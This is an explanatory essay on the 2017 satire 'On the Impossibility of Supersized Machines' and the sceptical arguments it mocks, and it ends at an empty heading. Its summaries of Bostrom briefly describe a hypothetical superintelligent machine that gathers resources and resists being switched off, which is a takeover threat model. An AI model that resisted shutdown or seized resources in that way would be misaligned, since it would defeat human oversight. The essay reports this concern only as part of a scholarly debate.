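# "On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines": the 2017 satire of arguments against superintelligence

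## The paper, its authors and the debate it mocked

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* is a nine-page satirical paper about artificial intelligence. Nine researchers posted it to arXiv, a public server for research papers, on 31 March 2017 and dated it 1 April. They wrote it in the style of a serious scholarly article, with seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. The conclusion is obviously false, since buses and many other machines are larger than people. The proofs follow the structure of arguments other writers had made that no machine can ever be more intelligent than a human being, but replace "intelligent" with "large".

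"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" parodies impossibility arguments, meaning arguments that superintelligence cannot exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it outperforms people only at arithmetic. The satire replaces superintelligence with the supersized machine, which is simply a machine larger than a human. The claim that superintelligence is impossible is much stronger than the claim that it is a long way off, improbable or harmless, but people often conflated these claims in the public debate before the satire.

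The authors, in arXiv order, are Ben Garfinkel, Miles Brundage, Daniel Filan, Carrick Flynn, Jelena Luketina, Michael Page, Anders Sandberg, Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Max Tegmark. The group was hardly neutral, since Brundage, Flynn, Sandberg and Snyder-Beattie worked at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose director, Bostrom, had written the book that set off the argument. Filan was at the University of California, Berkeley, and Tegmark, a physicist, was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The paper gives no affiliation for Garfinkel, Luketina or Page.

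### The debate after Bostrom's book

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in Britain in July 2014. He argues that a superintelligent machine would be very hard to control. Whatever its final goal, it would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, because it would need resources to achieve much of the goal and couldn't pursue it once off. The book reached the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books in August, the same month Elon Musk made headlines by agreeing that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Stephen Hawking warned that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates also expressed concern early in 2015.

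Sceptics answered quickly, some of them rudely. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected their epithets, including "technopanic", "alarmism" and "nerd Apocalypse". The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, held an event on the warnings. Its account, *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015), opens with the question of whether policymakers should worry or whether the concerns were hyperbole. About six months later, the foundation gave its annual Luddite Award to "artificial intelligence alarmists". In October 2016, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave a talk titled *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, and in February 2017, weeks before the satire, Sebastian Benthall posted a paper intended to refute Bostrom. On the other side, Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers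 On AI Risk*, a blog post of May 2015, lists researchers in the field who took the danger seriously.

The satire had a narrow target, since few of the sceptics were arguing that superintelligence was impossible. Yampolskiy sorts more than thirty objections into six groups, and "Superintelligence is Impossible" is one of thirteen technical ones. Most of the rest leave open whether superintelligence could exist and dispute whether it is near, dangerous, or worth spending money on now. He writes that even most people who do call it impossible assign it a very small probability, usually not zero.

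An exchange in *MIT Technology Review* in the autumn of 2016 shows how easily the narrow claim is confused with related ones. Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, was a prominent sceptic. In one talk he repeated Andrew Ng's comparison of people who work against evil AI to people who would hold up space flight for fear that Mars might get too crowded. On 20 September he published an article in the magazine under a headline denying that the experts thought superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. His evidence was a one-question survey that the AAAI, an American association of AI researchers, had sent on his behalf to 193 of its fellows in March, quoting a definition of superintelligence from Bostrom and asking when they thought "we will achieve" it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, of whom none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25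 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni combined the last two groups and concluded that, for some 92% of the respondents, superintelligence lay "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell objected to that addition. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, and he was certainly worried. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, they pointed out that the same replies would have supported a headline that 75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI inevitable. ("Inevitable" is also too strong, since a person can expect something without thinking it bound to happen.) The two readings differ only in how they group the 54 people who expected superintelligence but thought it more than 25 years away. Etzioni grouped them with the 20 who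 said never. One respondent had explicitly distinguished the two answers, writing "Centuries most likely. But not never" in a comment reproduced by the bioethics news site BioEdge.

Dafoe and Russell also complained that Etzioni had asked only about dates. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked researchers about consequences too, and by Dafoe and Russell's account more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or catastrophic for humanity. Dafoe and Russell warned against confident denials in general, using the example of Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive at the time. On 11 September 1933 he dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than a day later Leo Szilard invented the neutron-induced chain reaction. Etzioni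 replied on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and stood by his view that scientists should assess claims about AI risk with data.

His own data do show that real people held the position in the satire. Twenty established researchers answered "never", although some of them may have meant that people will choose not to build superintelligence, not that it is impossible.

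Garfinkel had also studied how to introduce general audiences to AI risk, and on 8 August 2016 he, Dafoe and Owen Cotton-Barratt released *A Survey on AI Risk Communication Strategies*. They recommended six "good practices", which Yampolskiy reprints. Speakers should guide the audience through its own thinking while stressing the technical nature of the subject, cite credible people such as Hawking, Russell and Gates, and draw comparisons with earlier technologies such as nuclear energy. They should leave out science fiction unless the gain in interest outweighs the loss of credibility, and avoid both vivid disaster scenarios and talks made up entirely of abstractions. In line with the advice on disaster scenarios, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that communication centred on existential risk had not produced sustained public mobilisation.

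### How the authors built the parody

The satire begins in the abstract, where prominent computer scientists, "along with academics in fields such as philosophy and physics", have come to believe that machines may one day be as large as humans. The obvious candidates for the philosopher and the physicist are Bostrom and Hawking, though Tegmark, who co-wrote the paper, is also a physicist.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* opens with the observation that every full-sized adult starts out as "an invisibly small cell", then gives a history of giants from the epic of Gilgamesh to modern films. This copies a standard opening for articles on AI risk. The Stream's *The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* goes straight from the warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates to the remark that dread of our own creations "is hardly new". The White House report on AI of October 2016, in a passage quoted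 in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), describes the loss of human control as a long-standing subject of science fiction which "recent pronouncements from some influential industry leaders" had highlighted. Etzioni told his audience that the first task was to separate the science from "the Hollywood hype". Each of these remarks is true, but none of them bears on what a machine can or cannot do. Replacing robots with giants makes the irrelevance easy to see, because stories about giants are plainly not evidence about how large a machine can be.

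Then come the seven arguments, which in brief are these:

- "Human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since height, weight and volume are different measures, so the claim that a machine might exceed it is empty.
- Human largeness is universal, which leaves no higher level for a machine to reach.
- A human and a machine together will always be larger than the machine alone.
- Human growth is so complex that engineers cannot hope to reproduce its results.
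- People believe in supersized machines for psychological reasons, so their belief deserves no credit.
- True largeness involves an inner experience that a machine lacks.
- Quantum mechanics and Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof in mathematics, rule supersized machines out.

Every one of them has a recognisable counterpart in writing about intelligence.

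Much of the comedy is in the footnotes and references. In one footnote Garfinkel and colleagues concede that lamp posts already exceed humans, but only in "narrow dimensions". This parodies sceptics who concede that a chess program or a calculator surpasses people in a narrow domain, but argue that this tells us nothing about intelligence in general. The argument is fair enough for a chess program, but it is suspect as a habit, because someone who calls each new achievement of machines "narrow" will never have to count any of them. The references are also part of the joke. They are real publications with next to no bearing on the claims they accompany, and a reader who skims will mistake the citations for support.

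The authors end by consoling the reader about human greatness, a word that can mean either size or worth. Sceptical writing on AI often ends in a similar way, by naming some faculty that will always be ours. Yampolskiy quotes an example from a 2017 paper by Adriana Braga and Robert Logan, who list qualities they say only humans have, including curiosity, imagination, wisdom, judgment "and even humor".

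Footnote 5 is less of a joke than the others. In it the authors admit that many of the worried academics claim only that it is worthwhile to prepare for an event even if it is distant or improbable. The footnote parodies careless polemicists who attack people for something they never said and bury the inconvenient fact at the bottom of the page. It also describes the real debate accurately. Bostrom wrote that it was "no part of the argument" of his book that a big breakthrough was close, a sentence that Dafoe and Russell quoted against Etzioni. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) makes the same claim at more length, arguing that the case for research now does not depend on human-level machines arriving within two decades, because the preparation itself will probably take several decades, as it does with climate change.

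The footnote explains why a critic would want an impossibility argument. Showing that superintelligence is probably centuries away does not refute the claim that preparing for it is worthwhile. To reject that claim without weighing costs and odds, the critic must establish with high confidence that superintelligence is impossible. The footnote also makes clear that the satirists are attacking only impossibility arguments. A reader could accept all seven jokes and still think that superintelligence is three hundred years away and will be perfectly friendly.

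### How a parallel argument works

The whole paper relies on parallel argument. To show that an argument's form is faulty, a critic constructs another argument of the same form about a different subject, choosing one that nobody could accept. Because the two arguments are analogous, a reader must accept both or reject both. The philosopher Juthe analyses the technique fully in *Refutation by Parallel Argument* (2008).

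Suppose a man declines a flu vaccine because his neighbour had one and still caught flu. He is reasoning that if somebody used a protection and came to harm anyway, the protection does not work. One way to test this reasoning is to apply it to another subject. If his neighbour took an umbrella yesterday and got wet anyway, it would follow that umbrellas do not keep off rain. The premise may well be true, since people do get wet under umbrellas on windy days, but the conclusion is plainly false. Reasoning of this form can therefore lead from a truth to a falsehood, so the man needs a better reason for refusing the vaccine.

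He may have one, and facts about umbrellas can't settle whether the vaccine works. Juthe says explicitly that the method refutes an argument but leaves its thesis open. The method also need not show exactly where the argument goes wrong.

Dafoe and Russell had used the method on Etzioni in a single sentence. They wrote that if we may ignore a catastrophe because most experts place it more than 25 years away, then by the same logic we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Garfinkel and colleagues do this seven times but never state the comparison, so the reader has to supply the original argument and notice the match.

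In a logic class, a counterargument can match the form of the original exactly. In an example from a set of Lander University notes, a psychologist reasons that some procrastinators are lazy and no self-actualized people are lazy, so some self-actualized people do not procrastinate. The reply uses the same form to argue that some animals are cats and no dogs are cats, so some dogs are not animals. Arguments about machine intelligence are seldom stated this formally, so a defender of one can answer the parody by identifying a difference between size and intelligence that keeps the parody's flaw from carrying over to the original argument.

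## Three arguments that deny machines can be compared with humans

Three of the seven mock proofs deny that machines can be compared with people in size. One is that size has too many measures, another is that people are already every size, and the third is that a person and a machine together are always larger than the machine alone. Garfinkel and colleagues name no sceptics, so a proof can be matched to a real writer only by its resemblance to that writer's argument.

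### Too many measures

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* argues that "human-level largeness" might refer to height, volume, weight, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". There are infinitely many such measures, and any machine will exceed people on some and fall short on others. It concludes that predictions of supersized machines are "not even wrong", the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's phrase for ideas too vague to be false.

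Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, makes the same argument about intelligence in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), also on his blog as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. The essay can't have been the satire's target, because *Wired* published it on 25 April 2017, more than three weeks after the satire came out.

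Kelly's evidence comes partly from animals. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He thinks machines are similar. A calculator beats us at arithmetic and a search engine beats us at memory, but no single entity will do everything better than we do. He also makes a physical comparison, writing that after 200 years of industry "there is no one machine that can beat an average human in everything".

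That may well be so, but it doesn't make "stronger than a human" meaningless when said of a forklift. The same goes for size. Here are rough figures for a person and a medium-sized tower crane, including the satirists' own silly measure (in metres, with logarithms to base 10):

| Measure | Person | Tower crane |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.7 m | 50 m |
| Weight | 70 kg | 100,000 kg |
| Volume of material | 0.07 m³ | about 13 m³ |
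| Log of girth × height squared | −0.13 | about 2,260 |

The crane is larger by all four measures, so nobody has to decide how much height counts against weight. But a five-metre ladder that weighs 15 kilograms is taller and lighter than a person, so whether it is "larger" depends on why someone is asking. Having many measures therefore leaves only some comparisons open.

One can always invent a measure on which the crane scores lower than the person. For example, if we divide each one's weight by the volume of the smallest box that would hold it, the person scores far higher, because a crane is mostly air. But a marble would score higher than both, and nobody would call that a measure of size.

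The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly along these lines in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at each of these skills, and so is far better at the position. Intelligence could also have many dimensions, and one entity could still be more intelligent than another by being superior in all of them. Felten expects machines to pass us gradually, in more and more dimensions, with no single moment when they overtake us.

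A reader asked in the comments whether we understand the components of intelligence as well as the skills of a centre fielder, which we can identify and measure. This is a real disanalogy between size and intelligence. It makes borderline cases harder to judge and lets both sides choose tests that favour them. But it doesn't justify calling the comparison "meaningless", since Kelly himself is confident that squirrels beat us at remembering acorns. Bostrom's definition also doesn't need a single scale. It requires superiority over humans in virtually all domains of interest, so a machine could meet it and still be worse than a squirrel at that task.

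### Trade-offs and free lunches

Kelly has a better argument than the one about meaninglessness. "You cannot optimize every dimension", he writes, so a mind built to do everything will lose to specialists. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed this in an essay of July 2017, now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines an organism that is fitter in every environment than anything living there now. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such an organism, but evolution could never produce it, because a gain in fitness in one environment tends to reduce fitness in another. Hoel thinks superintelligence can likewise be defined but is impossible.

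Hoel sets too high a standard, because his organism has to beat the best specialist in every niche, whereas a superintelligence has to beat only people. One of his readers pointed out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite trade-offs, and that machines can be very fast by human standards even though the speed of light limits them all.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel, gives reasons to think humans are far from the limit. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, shed its heat, run on little energy and serve a social animal that needs to be liked. An engineer can relax most of these constraints. People who are good at one kind of mental task also tend to be good at others, which is not what one would expect if each ability came at the expense of the rest. Hoel has since added a note conceding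 that single systems now do very well across many tasks. He expects human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further in a 2017 essay, writing that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence". He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.

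The theorem is correct, and a small case shows why. Suppose a predictor sees two coin flips and has to guess the third. If all eight possible sequences of three flips are equally likely, heads follows each opening pair as often as tails does, so every rule for guessing is right half the time.

But the world we live in does not treat all sequences alike. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in a reply to Chollet that MIRI published in December 2017, using a series of predictors:

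- A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance does perfectly with a coin of exactly that bias, and cannot adapt to any other.
- Laplace's rule of succession, after M heads and N tails, gives heads a chance of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails that comes to 5/6. It learns the bias of any coin.
- A person can also spot patterns. If the sequence runs heads, tails, tails, over and over, Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads and never does better, while a person soon predicts every flip.
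- Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and favours short ones, would in turn beat the person. No real computer can run it.

Each predictor succeeds in more environments than the one before it, but none is general in Chollet's sense. People are therefore more general than an octopus, though not perfectly general, and a machine could be more general than people without being perfectly general either.

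Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) accept Chollet's premise but see our narrowness as a reason to expect machines to overtake us. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that human intelligence is not general "in any meaningful way". One of them is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a fierce critic of people who predict human-level AI within a year or two. Yet they propose that the field aim to build a machine that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do. They say that even Magnus Carlsen, the best chess player in the world, is not good at chess compared with computers.

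### Uneven abilities in 2026

What survives of Kelly's argument is a factual claim about the ability profiles of real machines, which are very uneven. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that people were once paid to do, and counts how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a score of 41.3% for that model. The rise is steep, but the agent still fails on more than half the projects. (The index is also a hard test by human standards, since the projects come from many trades and no single freelancer could do them all.)

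The same Anthropic table has examples of both kinds of comparison. GPT-6 Astra scores higher than Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of scientific research, 68.1% to 58.7%, but lower on a broad academic exam, 57.2% to 67.7%, so the two are like the person and the ladder. The 5.2 generation of Claude scores higher than the 5.1 generation in every row, from robotics to protein design, as Felten's centre fielders would.

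Unevenness also shows up in very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Oran Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. That drop is less striking than it looks, because someone who gets 97% of questions right will get four independent ones all right only about 89% of the time. Visual perception was involved in 73% of all wrong answers, which is better evidence of uneven ability.

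Gaps of this kind change over time. The SimpleBench team, whose trick questions ordinary people once answered better than every model, has crossed out the words "Still Surpasses" in its own headline about human reasoning. A sceptic can reasonably say that today's machines are ahead in some things and behind in others. But to show that superintelligence is impossible, the sceptic must explain why the remaining gaps can never close, and the number of dimensions doesn't explain that.

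### Universal in principle

The next mock proof is that, even if size can be measured, no machine could ever really be larger than humans, because humans can already be any size. Anyone who wants to be taller can stand on a chair or climb onto another person's shoulders, and anyone who wants to be wider can put on a thick sweater. People have formed human towers 12 metres high, and no physical law sets an upper limit.

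The physicist David Deutsch defends a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people "universal explainers", meaning that a human being can come to understand anything that can be understood. On this view, no mind could be as far above ours as ours is above an ant's. Deutsch expects artificial minds to be possible and to have the same universality as ours, but he denies that there is a higher level for them to reach, which closely resembles the satire's argument.

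Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a related claim in an argument with LeCun in December 2025. He wrote that brains and AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines", able in theory to learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data (reported by the news site The Decoder in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Hassabis is trying to build very capable machines, so he clearly doesn't see the brain's universality as an obstacle to them.

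The mock proof treats the size people could reach as the size they already are. For any crane, enough people could form a taller pile, but the crane is still taller than the people on the building site. Machines can also be bolted together without limit, so the same reasoning would show that no human could ever be larger than a machine.

With thinking, the missing resource is usually time. A patient person with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program, one step at a time. Suppose the person manages one step a second and a modest processor does a billion. One second of the machine's work then takes the person nearly 32 years, and an hour takes about 114,000 years. The two are equal in principle, but in a timed chess game the person would run out of time during the first move. Even Kelly, a skeptic of superintelligence, made this point when he wrote that "all thinking is equivalent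 if you ignore time". Goldfeder and colleagues reply to Hassabis in the same way. They call it far from obvious that brains are approximately universal, and argue that even if so, finite time, memory and attention leave us able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Deutsch gives a good answer when he says that speed and memory depend on hardware, which people can add. We already do this with notebooks and computers, and may one day do it with attachments to the brain. If a machine's only advantage is speed, it has a better tool, not a better kind of mind, and we can use that tool too.

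This is a strong reply to anyone who imagines a superintelligence whose thoughts we could never follow. Yudkowsky gives the example of showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. They wouldn't recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Deutsch could answer that they could learn this, and they surely could, but it would take them a while, and a rival who already knew the physics would be ahead in the meantime.

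Bostrom defines superintelligence by performance, and a mind that works a million times faster than ours would greatly outperform us even if we could eventually understand everything it did. Deutsch's view limits what a superintelligence could be like, but it does not rule one out unless people can keep up by adding the same hardware to themselves, which depends on how well people and machines combine.

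### Human plus machine

"On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines" gives its shortest proof, with a footnote recommending further research on stilts, by arguing that no machine could ever be larger than that same machine and a human together, so machines can only supplement human largeness.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued similarly against the idea that AI will supersede humans. In a *Wired* essay quoted by MIT News, he proposed that we stop thinking of "humans vs machines" and consider the system that integrates them, "not artificial intelligence but extended intelligence". Kelly also expects the hardest problems to need new kinds of artificial thought working alongside our own.

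The premise is true for size, since a 70-kilogram person and a 100,000-kilogram crane together weigh more than the crane alone. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the question was whether the crane is larger than the person, and it is. Real arguments that humans and machines will always do better together have the same fault, because the machine could be far better than the person even if the team always won.

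For intelligence, the premise can also be false, because a person's and a machine's performance don't necessarily add up. Suppose a machine gives the right answer 90% of the time and a person 70%, and the person overrules the machine in a random fifth of cases. The pair will be right 86% of the time, which is worse than the machine alone. The pair does better than the machine only if the person is right more often than the machine in the cases where they overrule it.

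Chess was long the favourite example of a successful partnership between people and machines. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, and the next year he played a match in which both players could consult computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they managed the machines. Chess programs have since improved so much that a person who overrules one in a timed game is usually making a mistake. In Go, DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and, as Yudkowsky noted, learned to play far above human level in three days.

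Board games might be a special case, but there is broader evidence. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Those systems are now very old, but the pattern is what we would expect from the overruling example, and it does not depend on how good the AI of the day is.

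A later experiment found a much larger loss. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group without them. Some left out important details when they described the symptoms, and others did not take up a correct suggestion. A human and a machine together were therefore much "smaller" than the machine alone, although these were amateurs and a doctor would presumably have lost less.

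People still have something to add in many kinds of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. A competent colleague could presumably improve on what those models produced. But this is true of particular tasks in a particular year, and in chess people can no longer improve on the machine's play.

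A defender can make the weaker claim that a person working with a machine need never do worse than the machine alone, because the person is free not to interfere. This is true if the person knows when not to interfere. But if the person always defers to the machine, the pair only matches it, and the argument requires the pair to do better.

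## Four arguments from ignorance, motive, consciousness and mathematics

The other four mock proofs appeal to the mysteries of human growth, the psychology of believers in supersized machines, an inner kind of largeness and advanced mathematics. They don't depend on any difficulty in comparing machines with people. As before, the matches with real writers are inferences from resemblance.

### The mystery of human growth

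Biologists cannot explain in any detail how a fertilised egg becomes an adult. They know of genetic markers associated with large size, but have no complete theory of how those markers work. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* attributes this to the body's "irreducible complexity", a phrase that opponents of evolution use for organs they think natural selection could not have produced. It predicts that all future attempts to explain growth will fail too, and concludes that we will never build a machine larger than ourselves.

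Biologists' past failure doesn't show that they will always fail. Even if they did, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because people can build large ships without knowing how babies grow. In 1858, before anyone knew about genes, Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the 211-metre *Great Eastern*. The argument relies on the unstated premise that engineers can't surpass a human ability until they understand how humans acquire it.

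Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves relied on a similar premise in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They were responding to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045, an event known as the "singularity". Allen and Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which scientists need more and more specialised knowledge to make progress as they go deeper into a natural system. Without a deep understanding of cognition, they wrote, "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity".

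Allen and Greaves did consider other routes. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen thought that engineers were unlikely by 2045 either to duplicate a brain, because they would still need to know how its parts behave, or to build an equivalent from scratch, because the same brake would slow them down. AI Impacts objects that he gives no measure of how fast these fields move or how far they have to go, so his argument is hard to turn into a date. He and Greaves were arguing only about the date, since they supposed that a singularity "might one day occur".

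Engineers have since made most of their progress by building from scratch, without a theory of the brain. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets those numbers by repeated correction. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and predicts by multiplying its input by w. For an input of 2, the right answer is 6. If w starts at 1, the prediction is 2. The squared error is (2w − 6)², and its slope at w = 1 is −16, so raising w will reduce the error. Raising w by a tenth of the slope's size brings it to 2.6 and the prediction to 5.2. A second step, using the new slope, brings w to 2.92 and the prediction to 5.84.

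The program gets close to 3 without anyone telling it that the rule is "multiply by three". A large language model starts out in much the same way, with billions of weights, and has to predict the next piece of a text. Its engineers need to know how to measure and reduce its errors, but not how a person composes a sentence, and they know surprisingly little about how the finished network composes one.

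The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI risk, complained in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that many of AI's successes came from faster chips and more data, not from a better understanding of intelligence. He meant this as a reason to be unimpressed, but if engineers can succeed without that understanding, its absence is a weaker obstacle than Allen and Greaves supposed.

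The computer scientist Edward Fredkin said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." But flight also offers an example for the other side. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) quotes at length, pointed out that people had flown winged aircraft for over a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, as birds do. That took a mathematical understanding of stall, and more computing power would not have been enough. Ignorance can therefore delay a particular ability for a very long time.

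Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and do claim impossibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, now in its second edition (2025), they argue that mathematics rules out an AI equal to human intelligence. The argument runs roughly as follows:

- The human brain is a complex system. Among other things, its behaviour depends on much more than the last step or two of its history, and averaging over time and space loses information about it.
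- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates this system.
- Nobody can model a complex system mathematically well enough to predict what it will do.
- Human-level machine intelligence is therefore impossible, like a perpetual motion machine.

The parody doesn't address Landgrebe and Smith's claim about mathematics. The mock proof relies only on biologists' failure so far, whereas Landgrebe and Smith argue that modellers must always fail, because mathematics describes regularities and complex systems behave too irregularly for it.

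William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, doubts that they have shown this. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) points out that "cannot" may mean that nobody knows a method yet, or that no method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need to show that no method could exist, but they keep writing of "known" types of model, and they cite the opinions of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that no suitable new mathematics will come. They have no proof comparable to the one for their own example of a mathematical impossibility, the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop, because the existence of such a program would lead to a contradiction.

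Rapaport also rejects the claim that engineers have to emulate the brain, which is the hidden premise of the mock proof. A program can get the same results as a person without going through the same steps. He compares Landgrebe and Smith to people who argue that no ladder could be long enough to reach the moon, when a rocket could get there.

Landgrebe and Smith also argue, without relying on the difficulty of copying the brain, that any machine will have to act in a world full of complex systems. Rapaport replies that people have to do so too, and they manage with imperfect models. Landgrebe and Smith deny that they ever asked for perfection, and hold that human minds do not work like computers. They may be right about minds, but they still need to show that no computer could cope as well by other means. They also said it was impossible to collect the data needed to train a network to reply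 appropriately in any given conversation. By 2023 Rapaport thought ChatGPT arguably did reply appropriately, though without understanding what it was "saying".

### Fear of large things

Our ancestors had good reason to fear anyone larger than themselves, who might attack them or steal their mates. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* uses this to explain why people, especially "alpha males" in Silicon Valley, fear supersized machines. The paper concludes that because the belief comes from evolution rather than evidence, "we can safely assume this belief to be false".

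The phrase "alpha males" points to Pinker. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he had written that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He accepts, however, that an information processor could in principle exceed the human mind, although he doubts that anyone will ever have enough economic reason to build one that does. He denies that such a machine would want to take over. He argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Natural selection gave our species a taste for dominating rivals, which a machine need not share.

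Pinker's argument would be reasonable even without the reference to alpha males. Bostrom answers that a machine would gather resources even if it had no desire to dominate. In an example that MIRI quotes, it would do so even if its only goal were to calculate the digits of pi. He and Pinker disagree about what a superintelligence would do, not about whether one could exist.

The Los Angeles Times op-ed *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020) is closer to the mock proof. It traces the fear of an AI takeover to our discomfort with mixtures of matter and mind, such as the golem of Jewish legend. These mixtures frighten people, who then mistake their own fear for a threat. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* speculates that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might be less inclined to link intelligence with dominance.

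Even if both are right about where the fear comes from, it doesn't follow that the thing people fear is impossible. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging a belief by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but benzene does have a ring structure. The mock proof also undermines itself, because fearing larger people could only have helped our ancestors if larger people existed and were dangerous.

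Why someone holds a belief matters when you treat that belief as evidence. Suppose you give a claim a 30% chance of being true, and then learn that a friend believes it. Say she had an 80% chance of believing it if it's true and a 40% chance if it's false. You should then raise your estimate to 46% (0.24 divided by 0.52). But if such things have always frightened her, and she had an 80% chance of believing it either way, her belief isn't evidence and you should stay at 30%. The mock proof requires your estimate to fall to zero, but explaining her belief away only removes a reason to raise it.

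Dejan Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, makes a long case for suspicion in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025). He argues that science fiction has shaped what engineers expect, that talk of a singularity has religious overtones, and that leading AI companies warn of danger partly to win rules that favour them. Those companies do much of their work in secret, so the public often has to take their word for it, and it makes sense to ask what they stand to gain.

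Grba also makes arguments that don't depend on anyone's motives. Nobody has a precise definition of intelligence, and forecasters have no earlier superintelligence against which to check their predictions. He complains that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, which is unfair, since Bostrom's book has a chapter on possible paths to one. Grba concludes that nobody knows whether computers can emulate human intelligence. This is a reason for doubt, and the parody doesn't address it. The parody applies only where suspicion replaces evidence about machines. For example, Grba recounts the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur and supporter of effective altruism, a charitable movement that has funded much work on AI risk. The fraud has no bearing on what a machine can do.

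### "Truly" large

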